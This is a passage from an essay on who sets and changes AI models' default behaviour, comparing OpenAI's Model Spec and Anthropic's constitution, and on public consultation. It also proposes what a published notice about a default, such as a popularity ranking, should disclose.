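The Model Spec is more precise about who can override what. It ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules that nobody can change in a conversation come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of developers who build products on its models, and those of users. Guidelines on matters such as style come last, and a model can set them aside if the context suggests that it should. The default on contested questions is at the user level, so a user can change it with an explicit instruction,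 such as a request for the best case for one side. A developer can change it too, and the developer's instruction takes precedence if the two conflict.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a hint isn't enough to change this default. If the tone of a conversation could shift a model's view of the facts, users might not notice. An explicit instruction makes the change visible to the person who gives it, but someone using another company's product may never see the developer's instructions. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

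This ranking doesn't settle a disagreement between two people at the same level. When instructions of equal rank conflict, a model should follow the later one, which makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if two friends are taking turns typing, this rule would let whoever typed last decide.

Only OpenAI can change the default for everyone. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that what it means for a model to be helpful and safe comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and acknowledges that greater intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make. This is franker than claiming the default is neutral, though the company still chooses the values.

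OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the text in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and what models should tell users about their own limits. The notes don't mention a change to the default on contested questions.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, describes itself as the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be and says all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. *Claude's new constitution* names three parties whose interests and instructions Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products. The company can also give more specific guidance, for example on medical advice, provided it doesn't conflict with the constitution.

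The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution doesn't name who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since Anthropic will need to correct it. That is reasonable, but a company could name the people who approve changes and still let them act quickly. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the document as a contribution to transparency. He notes that it openly gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users and operators.

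A company's published document describes how it wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced models to trade off one stated principle against another. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized the principles differently. The researchers also found thousands of cases in which the principles contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. In those cases, the model's training, rather than the written default, determines the answer.

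*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) questions whether one company should look for a single right default. The paper argues that societies work because people have ways of resolving conflicts while continuing to disagree, not because everyone shares the same deep goals. Looking for one set of values for an AI system to follow may therefore mean that one group imposes its values on the rest. The paper also stresses that what is appropriate depends on the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer service agent.

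This is a good reason to let developers set many defaults, since they know more than OpenAI or Anthropic about what their product is for. It is a weaker reason for a general chatbot, which people use for everything from writing jokes to coping with grief. Developers also have their own interests. A shop might have its chatbot recommend the most popular product because it has the highest profit margin, and the shop would also decide whether to tell customers. If the aim is to resolve conflicts, users need a way to challenge a default as well as a way to switch it off for themselves. Dutch users had courts and a campaign group for such challenges.

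### Asking the public

Companies can also ask people outside the company what the defaults should be. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed and commented on proposed rules and examples of model behaviour. Their comments led directly to some changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. OpenAI calls its wider programme of public input "collective alignment" and says that several improvements in the September 2025 update of the Model Spec drew on it.

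A random sample of 1,000 people will usually show the share of the population that supports a rule to within about 3 percentage points. But a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would contribute only about 20 participants. If 14 of them wanted a different rule, the true share in the group could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. A company that wants to know whether a default harms sign language users would do better to recruit a few hundred of them than to enlarge the general sample.

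Participants also respond to the questions and proposals they are given. Someone may be able to choose between two rules about political questions without being able to object that both rely on how widely people accept a view. Unless the company commits in advance to following the results, it can ignore them. That isn't always a fault, since a majority might support a rule that would endanger a minority. But it makes the exercise a consultation, so the company can't claim that the public chose the default.

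A company could give participants more influence without handing over every decision by promising to adopt any proposal with broad support among groups that usually disagree, or else publish its reasons for refusing. It would have to choose the groups and the required level of support before seeing the votes, so that it couldn't pick the rule that gave the result it wanted.

### What a published default should state

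Someone who wants to challenge a default has to know what it is, and can't learn that from the word "popular" alone. A useful notice would state whose choices count, what counts as a choice, which rule combines the choices, who is likely to be served badly, and how to change the default. The table shows a possible notice for the earlier example of an app with 1,000 users, 200 of whom watch only clips in sign language.

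| Item | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Counted population | "Our community" | All 1,000 people who watched a clip in the past 30 days, including those with personalization on |
| Signal | "Engagement" | Watching at least half of a clip that the user chose to open |
| Rule | "Most popular" | The ten clips with the most viewers over those 30 days, counting each viewer once per clip |
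| Known losers | "Your experience may vary" | The 200 sign language users, because no signed clip reached the top ten |
| How to change it | "See settings" | A button above the list opens signed clips or followed accounts by date, and the app remembers the choice. A named team can change the default for everyone |

Companies are most likely to leave out the groups they know are worse off under the rule, since admitting this could attract complaints or lawsuits. Without that information, readers would have to run their own tests to find out how the rule affects people. A company can identify such groups only among those it has checked, so it should also name every group it checked. For very small groups, it may have to give approximate figures so that nobody can identify individual users.

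The usual objection to publishing the rule is that it helps people cheat. If everyone knows that the ranking counts viewers over 30 days, someone can create fake accounts to watch a clip. The risk is real, but sellers of fake views already work out much of the rule by trial and error. The app could publish everything in the table and still keep secret how it detects fake accounts. X goes further and publishes the code for Community Notes.

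A chatbot's developer would need to fill in the notice differently. The people counted would include the annotators, so the notice should give their number, countries and instructions. If a written policy overrides their judgments, the notice should identify the policy and who approved it. The developer often can't name one aggregation rule, because a model may give different recommendations from the same ratings. It could instead publish how often the model's recommendations fit each rule, as Du did, and repeat the test with every new version. It should also name the product it tested, since a developer's hidden instructions can change the default.

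The model can disclose some of this in its reply. In Du's example, it could recommend C, explain that C has the highest combined rating, and add that it would recommend D if the two people wanted to protect whoever is less satisfied. This takes one extra sentence. If they read the reply together, the person who rated C at 1 can object before they book.
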